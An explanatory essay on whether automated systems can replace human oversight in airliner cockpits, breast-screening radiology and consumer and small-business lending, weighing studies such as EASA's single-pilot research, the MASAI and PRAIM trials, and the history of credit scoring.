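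The sleeping pilot is a weaker backup than one in the next seat. Earlier research found that people can think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking. The experiment found no such effect when crews dealt with an engine fire soon after one pilot woke, but few crews took part. Pilots also doubted that anyone, especially a captain who wakes up to an emergency, would obey a rule to stay out of decisions for a fixed time after waking.

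A sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves far less time. At 35,000 feet, a person can act effectively for 15 to 30 seconds. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what had happened and put on a mask within that time. Rutten and colleagues could not say whether 15 seconds is enough.

#### Workload and cross-checking

In the A350 simulator, a complex system failure could push the lone pilot's workload high, though crews varied a great deal. When a passenger fell ill, pilots who woke their colleague early had an easier time than those who waited. One pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. This was a single case in a simulator, but it is the kind of mistake a second pilot is there to catch. The researchers found no technology or procedure that would replace that check for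 every task.

The lone pilot would also have to stay strapped in, without a toilet break, for up to two and a half hours. Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between toilet visits on average.

### Not shown is different from impossible

Rutten and colleagues concluded that they could not currently demonstrate an equal level of safety. EASA added in its own summary that the finding takes "the current cockpit design" as its reference and holds within the limits of the research. The conclusion reflects missing evidence, some of which the manufacturers had not supplied. The proposal depends on new equipment, and the researchers write repeatedly that they could not judge how well a planned system would work because they had no details of it.

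The study can't show that a better cockpit would fail, though a manufacturer that withholds its designs can't fairly object that they haven't been found safe. The finding on incapacitation is firmer than the rest because the researchers could examine existing sensors, which they found less accurate than a co-pilot.

In August 2025, the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) and the international federations of transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA) submitted a paper to the UN's aviation agency. *Extended Minimum Crew Operations* quotes the study's conclusion correctly, but then says that IFALPA "concurs" that the risks are beyond tolerable levels, a claim the researchers had not made.

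The federation's other arguments don't depend on this reading. It says that pilots often sleep badly in flight, so more chances to rest may not produce better-rested crews. It also says that two pilots sitting side by side notice each other's gestures and hesitations, which a ground operator or a computer would miss. Its last argument is that new pilots learn much of the job during long hours with experienced ones, and a large generation of pilots is about to retire. The manufacturers' design aims don't address this last argument.

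A white paper on Cleared to Dream, an ALPA website, makes a less convincing argument. It estimates that 99.9994 percent of the malfunctions in which pilots intervene end without an accident, and credits teams of at least two pilots with some 50 million such outcomes. Airliners nearly always have two pilots in the cockpit, so the 50 million includes any malfunctions that one pilot could have handled alone.

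### What regulators have decided since

EASA had already slowed its plans before the study appeared. In January 2025 it moved its target for the cruise proposal from 2027 to 2030, according to Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. The same month, it said that cockpits would have to change first, as Gilbert notes in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*. EASA now wants manufacturers to introduce a "smart cockpit" on two-pilot flights to reduce the pilots' workload and monitor their alertness. The agency will consider smaller crews only if data from those flights prove the smart cockpit's benefit.

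The clearest decision of 2026 was to require more pilots. On 29 September, the FAA ended long-standing exemptions that let one person fly certain older Cessna Citation business jets designed for a crew of two. *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency did so because the exemptions did not "provide an equivalent level of safety". The agency had found falsified records and improper training, and that these jets had accidents at roughly twice the rate of Citation models approved for one pilot.

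This is poor evidence against single-pilot flying itself, since both groups of jets had one pilot. The FAA also calculated the rate per aircraft rather than per hour flown, so jets that fly more would look more dangerous. Two industry groups have questioned the decision, and one has requested the data. If the difference is real, it suggests that cockpit design and training quality matter a great deal when one person flies alone.

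Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA was moving towards specific requirements for AI in aviation. The unions have hardened their position, and in December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the pilots' campaign for two pilots on every passenger aircraft. The ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* still describes the cruise plan as a proposal.

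### Flights on which no pilot acts

Some small aircraft can already land without help from a pilot. The FAA first certified Garmin's emergency autoland system in 2020. A passenger can start it with a button if the pilot collapses, or it can start automatically. It selects an airport, reports the emergency to controllers in a synthetic voice, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

Its first use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025, when a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air carrying two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system switched itself on and landed the aircraft near Denver. According to the operator, both pilots were conscious and chose to leave the system in control because they faced cloud, ice and mountains and didn't know why the pressure had gone. By that account, the pilots were supervising a system designed to take over when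 a pilot can't fly.

One good landing can't show that such a system is reliable enough for an airliner with 300 passengers, but it is relevant to the proposal to fly with one pilot. If that pilot collapses during take-off or landing, something else has to take control almost at once. Rutten and colleagues conclude that a single-pilot airliner would in practice have to be able to fly itself. The pilot would mostly monitor, and would make decisions when something unforeseen happened. An airliner safe enough for one pilot would therefore be close to one that could fly with none. The remaining reasons to keep the last pilot would be to handle rare events, or that passengers might refuse to board without one.

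In October 2023, China's aviation regulator certified a passenger aircraft that flies with no pilot on board, the EH216-S. Built by EHang, it is an electric aircraft with sixteen propellers, two passenger seats and no flight controls for the passengers. It follows a preset route while staff in a control centre on the ground supervise and can intervene. In March 2025, the regulator gave two companies certificates to carry paying passengers.

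The EH216-S disproves the claim that no regulator would ever let passengers fly without a pilot aboard, but it is weak evidence about airliners. It makes short trips at low altitude, and a crash would kill two people and perhaps some on the ground. An airliner may be hours from the nearest runway with hundreds aboard. Regulators already accept a higher risk in small aircraft because a crash would kill fewer people.

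### Who has to prove what

Anyone who wants to remove a pilot must show that the change is at least as safe as current practice. Similarly, the manufacturer of a new airliner has to show that its proposed crew is sufficient. If the evidence is unclear, the pilot stays. Nobody has to prove that the second pilot is worth having, just as nobody in 1981 had to prove that two people were better than one.

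Two-person crews could be proven safe because smaller jets such as the first DC-9 had flown with two pilots since the mid-1960s. Large airliners have no comparable record with one pilot, and fatal accidents are now so rare that building such a record would be hard. Suppose an airline wants to show with 95 percent confidence that single-pilot flights have fewer than one fatal accident per four million flights. If the chance of a fatal accident on each flight is *p*, the chance of *n* flights in a row without one is about *e*^(−*np*), which falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3. The airline would therefore need about 12 million flights without a fatal accident. At a thousand flights a day, this would take 33 years, and the airline would need permission to start.

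Regulators must therefore rely on simulators, analysis and experience from flights with two pilots aboard. EASA plans to test the smart cockpit on normal flights, which would show whether an alertness monitor works. The tests would reveal less about how pilots behave after two hours alone, because a colleague would be sitting beside them.

The savings are also modest, because a pilot's pay is spread over all the passengers on a flight. If a pilot costs $300 an hour, removing one from an eight-hour flight with 300 passengers saves $2,400, or $8 a passenger. Most of an airline's other costs are for fuel, aircraft, maintenance, airport charges and cabin crew. In 2017 the bank UBS estimated that pilotless airliners could save about $35 billion a year, roughly 5 percent of what the world's airlines then spent.

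That is still a lot of money in an industry with thin profit margins, and the unions say the proposals are only about cutting costs. But the cruise proposal may not deliver even its small share of the savings. Rutten and colleagues expected airlines to pay for new systems, procedures and training. They also saw no sign that regulators would let pilots stay on duty longer, and without that change they did not expect smaller long-haul crews to save money.

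## Radiology: the claim that a doctor must read every scan

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images, such as CT scans, chest X-rays and mammograms (X-rays of the breast), and report their findings to the doctor treating the patient. In 2016 a leading computer scientist predicted that software would soon do this better than radiologists. In 2020 two American medical societies told a regulator that software safe enough to replace a radiologist was far off. Much of the best evidence since then comes from breast screening, where many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. Some programmes have already replaced the second reader with software.

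### What Hinton predicted

"People should stop training radiologists now," said Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, at a conference in Toronto. The New Republic quotes him as saying that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" and calling this "just completely obvious". Deep learning is the method of training large neural networks on many examples. He then added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

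The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction that software would do the diagnostic reading without human help from his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice follows only if reading scans is most of the job and hospitals let software do it, and Hinton had no special knowledge of either.

Hinton's advice was bad. According to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and average pay had risen 48 percent in ten years, to $520,000. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a newer average of $571,000 and counts 7,469 job postings in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. The number of active radiologists in the country grew by only about 10 percent over the decade, while their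 caseload rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025. Training takes five or six years, so a doctor who took Hinton's advice in 2016 would have been missing from the workforce as the shortage grew.

Hinton has since written, in an email to the reporter Steve Lohr, that he spoke too broadly in 2016, meant only the analysis of images, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Lohr (2025), in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, reports that Hinton now expects "a combination of A.I. and a radiologist" to interpret most images within a few years. Hinton did not limit his claim to image analysis in 2016, and his advice to stop training radiologists is hard to read as a comment on only one part of their job. The narrower claim should still be judged separately.

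Hinton's narrower claim held for part of the task of reading scans. On mammograms, it was close to right and nearly on time. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial that ran from April 2021 to June 2022, compared three ways of reading the scans of 55,581 women. Two radiologists found 250 cancers, one radiologist with software found 261, and software alone found 246, according to Healthcare in Europe. But a mammogram program checks one kind of image for one thing, while a radiologist who opens a chest scan to look for a blood clot may also notice a tumour, a broken rib or a misplaced tube.

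### What the radiologists' societies predicted

After the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held a workshop on AI in February 2020, the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) wrote to the agency about autonomous reading, in which software reports a medical image and no clinician looks at it. According to Ridley, in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, the societies said the public would need assurance that such software was as safe as the physicians it replaced. "We believe this level of safety is a long way off," they wrote. They asked the FDA to delay creating a route to approval for such software until hospitals had used supervised tools more widely and documented their safety.

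The societies gave two main reasons. Hospitals use different scanners and settings, so a program that works in one may fail in another. There was also no established way to ensure that a program kept working well over the years. The societies did favour some autonomous software, which would look for undiagnosed chronic disease, such as osteoporosis, on scans taken for other reasons and send the result straight to the patient's care team. This would add a finding to the radiologist's report without replacing any of the radiologist's reading.

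The letter is harder to score than Hinton's forecast because "a long way off" has no date. Its prediction was also about safety, so a regulator's approval counts against it only as far as good evidence supports that approval. The societies were more specific when they named software that identifies normal examinations as an example of what was not yet safe, and two companies have since obtained European certificates for such software.

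### Scans that no doctor has to read

The first exception, IDx-DR, came before the letter. The FDA authorised it in April 2018 to examine photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. A primary care clinic can take the photographs and act on the result without any clinician interpreting them. Mousa lists the approval's narrow conditions. The patient must be an adult with no earlier diagnosis of such damage. If glare or poor focus spoils the picture, the software must withhold a result and refer the patient to an eye specialist. IDx-DR refutes the claim that a doctor must interpret every medical image. It is weaker evidence about radiology, because eye specialists normally read retinal photographs.

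In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a European certificate for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays that it classifies as clearly normal and leaves the others to a radiologist. On 2 September 2026 Vara (2026), a company in Berlin, announced a certificate for what it calls autonomous triage in breast screening. The software scores each mammogram for signs of cancer. If the score is low enough, the software reports the examination as normal and no radiologist reads it. At least one radiologist reads every other examination. The certificate covers only organised screening of women without symptoms, so it does not apply to a woman who has found a lump.

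Radiologists handle only the exceptions, so none will see a cancer that the software classifies as clearly normal. Vara guards against such misses with ATMON, a system that monitors whole sites instead of single scans. ATMON sets the score below which scans go unread at each site, then tracks changes in the X-ray equipment, daily performance signals, and the rates at which the site finds cancers and recalls women for more tests. If any of these moves outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists. The system addresses both worries in the 2020 letter and anticipates the human oversight that European law will require of such systems from August 2028.

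ATMON should quickly catch a shift in scores caused by a new X-ray machine, but a slow rise in missed cancers is much harder to detect. The typical site in PRAIM, the main study of Vara's software, screened about 2,000 women a month and found about 12 cancers. Chance alone would often change the monthly count by three or four, so a month with a quarter fewer cancers would be weak evidence of a problem. Cancers in unread scans would be found only later, when a woman noticed a lump or came back for her next screening.

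A European certificate lets a company sell a product but does not oblige anyone to use it. Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, wrote in a company post that screening programmes will not adopt the new mode "tomorrow" and that some national guidelines do not yet allow it. The certificate therefore disproves the claim that no regulator would ever allow a screening mammogram to go unread by a person, but the claim that a person reads every one has not yet failed.

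### PRAIM tested a different arrangement

Vara calls PRAIM an important part of the evidence for its certificate. But PRAIM tested radiologists who could use the software while they read, and two radiologists still read each scan. It did not test autonomous triage, as The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out.

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed the results of 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either was suspicious, they discussed the case with a senior colleague and decided whether to recall her. Each radiologist could use an ordinary viewer or Vara's. Vara's software tagged examinations "normal" if it rated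 them clearly unsuspicious. Its "safety net" alerted radiologists when they judged an examination unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious. The AI group was the 260,739 women whose mammograms at least one radiologist read in Vara's viewer.

Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other, an increase of 17.6 percent. They recalled slightly fewer women in the AI group, 37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3. The safety net led to the diagnosis of 204 cancers that the readers would otherwise have missed.

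These rates are statistically adjusted, and the adjustment makes a large difference. The radiologists could see the "normal" tags in their work list before choosing a viewer, and some read the tagged scans in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual one for the harder cases. As a result, the two groups had different mixes of patients. The researchers had to drop their original analysis and reweight the data to compare similar cases, a step a randomised trial would not have needed. Before reweighting, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, and the AI group had the higher recall rate, 44.5 against 38.4. Several checks supported the adjusted result, including one that looked for an effect where there should have been none and found almost nothing.

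Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read the tagged scans, which were 56.7 percent of the total, detection would still have been 16.7 percent higher than in the control group and recalls 15 percent lower. But the 20 cancers that radiologists found among the 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group, about one for every 7,700 scans, would have been missed. The safety net helped to find many more cancers, 204, but this doesn't justify the loss, because a programme could keep the safety net and still have radiologists read the tagged scans. The argument for leaving scans unread has to rest on saving radiologists' time and sparing women needless recalls.

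Even with two readers, some human checks in PRAIM were brief. Radiologists using Vara's viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination tagged normal and 30 seconds on one with no tag or alert. An experienced reader can dismiss an ordinary scan quickly, so 16 seconds for four images doesn't prove that the review was nominal. But the shorter time does mean that the software was already directing radiologists' attention.

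### How Sweden removed the second reader

The Swedish MASAI trial is better evidence because it randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI. The software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

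Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues counted 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the control group, a reduction of 44 percent. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is 1.15 readings per woman instead of 2.07. Most women in the AI group therefore had one human reader instead of two, but all of them still had at least one. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that more cancers were also detected in the AI group, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 in the control group.

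Finding more cancers is not always good, since some of them would never have harmed the woman. A better test is how many cancers the screening missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The difference, which headlines called a 12 percent fall, has a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening was at most 20 percent worse on this measure, but it did not show that the new method prevents interval cancers. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was 80.5 percent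 with AI and 73.8 percent without, and false alarms were equally common in both groups.

The second reader of mammograms proved easier to replace than the second pilot, partly because a trial could measure what the reader contributed. Screening finds five or six cancers per 1,000 women, so a trial of 106,000 women includes several hundred cancers, and follow-up reveals many of those the readers missed. Fatal airline accidents are far too rare for a similar trial to measure what a second pilot contributes. A single error can also do more harm in aviation, because a crash can kill hundreds of people while a missed cancer harms one woman.

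Hospitals have acted on these results. At Capio St Göran's Hospital in Stockholm, one radiologist and a program have read screening mammograms since June 2023, according to Karolinska Institutet (2023). Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, says in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that many Swedish regions have started to introduce the technology. A claim that screening needs two human readers has therefore failed in parts of Sweden. MASAI provides no evidence for removing the last human reader, and AJMC reports that Gommers did not think the results supported replacing professionals.

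### The mammography software that passed its tests

Earlier software had also looked good in trials. In the 1990s companies developed computer-aided detection, which marked suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to examine. Mousa reports that in early tests, radiologists who used the software were more accurate than those who didn't. The FDA approved the first system in 1998, and in 2001 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began to pay radiologists about $7 extra for each mammogram they read with such a system. By 2010 radiologists were using the software on roughly 74 percent of the country's mammograms.

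The software did not help patients. Researchers examined 430,000 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 clinics in three states, seven of which had adopted the software. Doctors at those seven clinics performed 20 percent more biopsies but did not find more cancer. A later review of many studies compared the software with a second human reader. The software led to 10 percent more recalls without finding more cancers, while the second reader found more cancers and slightly reduced recalls. Medicare stopped paying extra for the software in 2018.

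One possible cause is automation bias, since in laboratory studies readers have taken the lack of a mark as a sign that a scan was clean. Tests also may not measure how people work in a clinic. Mousa cites a study of 27 mammogram readers in which accuracy on a standard test set had essentially no relation to accuracy on real patients. Good benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence for any tool, and MASAI deserves more weight because it took place within ordinary screening.

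This story is weak evidence that a doctor must keep reading scans, though people sometimes use it to argue that. A doctor read every one of those mammograms, so the combination of doctor and software failed. Results from old programs also can't show whether today's software would do better with a doctor or alone.

### What kept the doctor

Technical weakness explains part of it. Programs often do worse on images from hospitals whose scans weren't used to train them, with accuracy falling by as much as 20 percentage points, according to Mousa. Of the programs in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38 percent had been tested on data from only one hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that labels surgical staples as bleeding. The problem persists in newer systems. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated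 Google's mammography software on past scans from Britain's National Health Service, where it caught 54 percent of cancers and the first human reader caught 44 percent. These figures are low because they include cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. The researchers then ran the software at 12 working sites, without letting it affect patients, and had to reset its threshold because the new scans differed from the old ones.

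American rules also make it harder to win approval for an autonomous tool than for an assistive one. The maker of an assistive tool only has to show the FDA that the tool performs as well as one already on sale, because a physician will still read the scan. The maker of an autonomous tool must also prove that it will recognise and refuse scans it can't handle, such as blurred ones or those from an unfamiliar machine. This requirement is reasonable, since a hidden fault could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed, but it gives companies a reason to keep a doctor in the loop even if their software could work without one.

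Insurers also fear one fault repeated many times. According to Mousa, malpractice policies now often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and the standard wording is that "no indemnity is afforded for diagnoses generated autonomously by software". One insurer calls its clause an "Absolute AI Exclusion". A hospital that let software sign reports would have to bear the risk itself or find someone else to bear it. The maker of IDx-DR took on this risk by promising to compensate clinics for damages caused by the software's errors, provided they follow the FDA's conditions. Liability therefore allows autonomous reading only if a company is confident enough to pay for the mistakes. How a jury would divide the blame is less certain, and researchers have begun to study it with mock trials.

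Medicare and Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes. An American hospital that drops the physician therefore loses the whole fee to save part of a salary. American mammograms also usually have only one human reader, so removing one, which in Sweden still leaves a radiologist, would leave none.

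The most popular explanation for why radiologists have survived is that they do much more than read scans. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that staff radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images, and the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. Faster reading can also increase demand for scans. When hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists read faster, and Americans' use of imaging rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008. These facts explain why hospitals still employ radiologists, but a radiologist reads every scan for other reasons: regulation, insurance, payment and the software's remaining weaknesses.

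### The dispute in New York

Mitchell Katz runs NYC Health + Hospitals, America's largest public hospital system, which has 11 hospitals. In March 2026 he told a panel that hospitals "could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if they took on the regulatory challenge. Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system* reports that he wanted software to read breast scans first and radiologists to look only at those it found abnormal. He asked the other hospital chiefs on the panel why they shouldn't press New York State to allow it. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with little money to spare, called the idea a "game-changer".

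Another panellist, David Lubarsky of the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, said that when his system's software gives a negative result to a woman not at high risk, it is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. In MASAI's control group, where two radiologists read every scan, nearly 18 women in 10,000 went on to have an interval cancer. Lubarsky's figure is more likely to be lower because it covers women at lower risk or follows them for a shorter time than because the software is that much better.

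Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that AI-only reads "would immediately result in patient harm and death", and that hospital administrators were easily fooled by AI companies. AI-only reading is certain to cause some harm in a large enough programme, since software misses some cancers, but radiologists miss cancers too. His prediction is informative only if it means that AI-only reading would harm more women than current practice does. PRAIM's estimate for unread scans suggests otherwise, though it comes from German screening and software set up for it. Katz had proposed leaving unread every scan that the software called negative, not only the clearly normal ones.

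Jack Brunner, the director of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, disputed the financial argument. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports his figures from a conference in April. The department spends $9.2 billion a year, less than 1 percent of it on radiologists' labour, and expects a deficit of $1.2 billion within four years. Replacing them all would save less than $92 million a year, before paying for the software. That would not close the deficit, but it is still a large sum, and Katz had argued for wider access to breast screening as well as for savings. Brunner also doubted that lawyers and legislators would let the rules change easily.

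In the United States, companies are seeking approval for software that drafts a report and leaves the final version to a radiologist. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (June 2026) describes an Aidoc program that writes preliminary reports on chest X-rays, and *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (November 2026) announces the same designation for a rival's software. The designation speeds up the FDA's review but is not an approval.

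## Credit: the claim that lending needs a loan officer's judgement

Lenders can test a formula more quickly and safely than airlines or hospitals can. A borrower either repays or doesn't, so a lender that tries out a scoring formula can count many of the formula's bad approvals within a year or two, without risking anyone's life. The lender also bears most of the cost of those mistakes. These conditions helped lenders hand loan decisions over to formulas early, although bankers had long described lending as a matter of knowing people.

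A lender rarely learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so a wrong refusal hurts the applicant but does not appear as a loss in the lender's accounts.

### What the officer was supposed to know

American businessmen set up the first consumer credit bureaus in the nineteenth century. *Credit Scoring in the United States* (Kiviat 2019) describes how their agents asked around about people's debts and about habits that might reflect on their character, such as drinking and gambling. Department stores later employed credit managers to decide which customers could buy on credit. Part of that job was to make inferences about the customer, according to Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms*.

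In December 1912 a congressional committee asked the banker J. P. Morgan whether lenders based credit mainly on a borrower's money or property. "The first thing is character," he replied. He had an interest in giving this answer, because the committee was investigating whether he and a few other bankers controlled the country's credit, and it made their lending sound less like favouritism.

Morgan's remark supports two claims. The first, that character affects whether people repay, is plausible. The second, that only a person can judge character, is not quite what Morgan said. If payment records reflect how honest and careful people are, a formula could disprove the second claim without disproving the first.

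### How a scorecard works

A scorecard gives points for each fact about an applicant and adds them up. Suppose the bank that received the $15,000 roof loan application uses this one:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Years in current job | Under 2: 10; from 2 to 5: 25; over 5: 40 |
| Home | Rents: 15; owns: 35 |
| Share of credit card limits in use | Over 70 percent: 10; from 30 to 70 percent: 30; under 30 percent: 55 |
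| Missed payments in the past two years | Two or more: 0; one: 30; none: 60 |

The roof owner has held her job for six years (40 points), owns her home (35), uses 45 percent of her card limits (30) and has missed one payment (30). Her score is 135.

To set the points, a statistician compares past borrowers who repaid with those who defaulted, and gives more points to the answers that were more common among those who repaid. The statistician can also scale the points so that adding a fixed number doubles the odds of repayment. If the odds are 10 to 1 at 100 points and double every 20 points, then a score of *s* means odds of 10 × 2^((*s* − 100)/20) to 1. At 135 points the odds are about 34 to 1, or a 2.9 percent chance of default.

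The bank then chooses its cut-offs. If it earns $1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses $10,000 on a default, it breaks even at repayment odds of 10 to 1, so it refuses everyone below 100 points. It approves everyone with 140 or more, where the chance of default is at most 2.4 percent, and sends the rest to an officer. The roof owner is in this middle group. The officer may find that she missed the payment during a hospital stay and approve the loan. Had she paid on time, she would have scored 165 and the bank would have approved her loan without an officer's review.

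The officer here handles exceptions, and the width of the middle band determines how many. A bank that uses the same scorecard but sets both cut-offs at 120 has no officer in the loop for any applicant.

Lenders used point systems before they had computers to run them. In the 1950s, the mail-order company Spiegel's had teams of women work out scores with boxes of punch cards and 42-pound calculators, according to Poon (2017). The engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded Fair, Isaac & Company, now called FICO, in 1956. Two years later, according to an account repeated in Integra Credit's *When Was the Credit Score Invented?*, they offered a scoring system to 50 large lenders, and only American Investment, a finance company in St. Louis, accepted.

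Saying no to a two-year-old company did not amount to a prediction, though the other 49 are often cast as doubters. Some may have believed that a formula could never judge character, but others may just have been busy. The spread of scoring is also imperfect evidence that it worked, since Poon attributes it largely to Fair, Isaac's persistent selling. Lenders could check the sales pitch, however, by scoring their own old files and seeing whether the low scorers were the ones who had defaulted. Later accounts credit the early systems with cutting late payments by 20 to 30 percent at about the same volume of lending.

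### Cards and personal loans

Credit cards suited scoring best. Issuers receive huge numbers of similar applications and risk little money on each, partly because they can start a customer on a low limit and raise it later. In 1989 Fair, Isaac introduced a general score based on credit bureau records, so lenders no longer had to build their own scorecards. Software now approves applications for ordinary cards in seconds, and the claim that a person must judge each applicant has proved wrong for these cards.

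The claim has also failed for many personal loans. Upstart, an American company that runs an online marketplace for loans from banks and investors, reported that 91 percent of loans in the second quarter of 2026 went through with "no human involvement required by the Company", down from 92 percent a year earlier (Upstart, 2026). The marketplace handled 558,014 loans and credit-line withdrawals that quarter, but the 91 percent figure excludes the withdrawals.

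The 91 percent is the share of loans taken out that involved no work by Upstart's own staff. Work by people outside the company isn't counted. For personal loans, the measure covers everything from the first request for a rate until the borrower has the money. For car and home loans it stops at approval, because some local rules and outside parties require a person to act before the money moves. Fewer than one in five rate requests on the marketplace ended in a loan, and the measure leaves out the rest. If an employee asked an applicant for a payslip and the applicant gave up, that case would not lower the 91 percent. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many applicants were checked by Upstart's staff.

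Upstart's results also show a weakness of formulas built on past loans. The company expects the personal loans it arranged from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2024, and in the last quarter of 2024, to earn less than their target returns. It expects those from 2025 onwards to meet their targets, and attributes the improvement to more cautious lending, a steadier economy and better models. A loan officer might not have foreseen the earlier shortfall either. But when one model prices hundreds of thousands of loans, its errors all go in the same direction, whereas a hundred officers would probably have made different errors.

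### Mortgages after 1995

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are companies that Congress created to buy mortgages from American lenders. In 1995 both introduced automated underwriting systems. A lender's employee enters the borrower's income, debts, credit record and down payment, and the system either accepts the loan's credit risk or refers the loan to a human underwriter.

Gates, Perry and Zorn (2002), in *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending*, compared Freddie Mac's automated underwriting system with human underwriters and found that the system predicted defaults more accurately. It could therefore approve more borrowers at the same level of risk, especially people whom lenders had served poorly. Freddie Mac had an interest in this result, and its staff took part in the study.

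After a loan application is accepted, somebody may still have to check payslips, value the house and confirm who owns it. In Upstart's home lending, just over a quarter of loans were fully automated in the first quarter of 2026, far below the company's overall share, according to Upstart's *UPST Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). The claim that mortgages need a person's judgement has thus held for part of the task, because people still do much of the checking of facts even though software has taken over much of the judgement about credit risk.

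Some of the best evidence that lending needs a loan officer's judgement comes from the mortgage boom of the 2000s. Lenders were selling mortgages to investors, who often treated a credit score of 620 as a dividing line, so loans just above it were easier to sell than loans just below it. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys and colleagues (2010) found that the easier-to-sell loans defaulted 10 to 25 percent more often, even though their borrowers had slightly higher scores.

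The likely explanation is that lenders examined borrowers below 620 more closely and turned away some who looked bad in ways the score had missed. In a 2014 reply, Bubb and Kaufman argue that the difference came from cut-off rules lenders had adopted for other reasons, not from easier loan sales. On either account, lenders who looked more closely found information the score did not contain. The study also shows that lenders have much less reason to check borrowers when they sell the loans, because they pass on much of the loss from a bad decision.

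### Small firms and soft information

Around 2000, economists restated the old claim about character more carefully. They distinguished hard information, such as a payment record, which anyone can read off a screen, from soft information, such as an officer's impression that the owner of a small firm is honest. Jeremy Stein, an economist at Harvard, argued in 2002 that small, decentralised organisations have an advantage when information is soft and "cannot be credibly transmitted". A local officer who knows the owner can act on that knowledge, but head office can't verify it, so a large bank will rely on hard information. Stein had no commercial interest in the claim, and he did not predict that officers would always decide.

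Banks behaved roughly as this theory implies. *Cookie Cutter vs. Character* (Cole, Goldberg and White, 2004) found that large American banks relied on standard measures from financial statements when they lent to small firms, while small banks gave more weight to the borrower's character.

Fair, Isaac had nevertheless begun selling scorecards for small-business loans in the mid-1990s. Their builders found that the owner's personal credit history strongly predicted whether the firm would repay, so a record of paying household bills on time partly replaced the loan officer's impression. In a January 1998 survey of the largest American banking companies by Frame, Srinivasan and Woosley, 62 percent of respondents used scoring for small-business loans. The three economists estimated that scoring was associated with an 8.4 percent larger share of such loans in a bank's portfolio. Some banks let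 the score decide the application, while others gave it to an officer as one more piece of evidence, so the 62 percent does not measure how often banks had removed the officer from the decision.

Some lenders have since removed the officer from small loans. MYbank, a Chinese online bank founded in 2015, advertises a "310 model": three minutes to apply on a phone, one second for approval and zero human interaction. MYbank reports that more than 72 percent of the 3 million borrowers it added in 2023 had never had a business loan from a bank. That undercuts the idea that firms without a banking history need an officer to vouch for them. But the average loan was only 72,000 yuan, about $10,000. The description of the 310 model also comes from the bank's own publicity, which doesn't show how often staff step in when something looks wrong.

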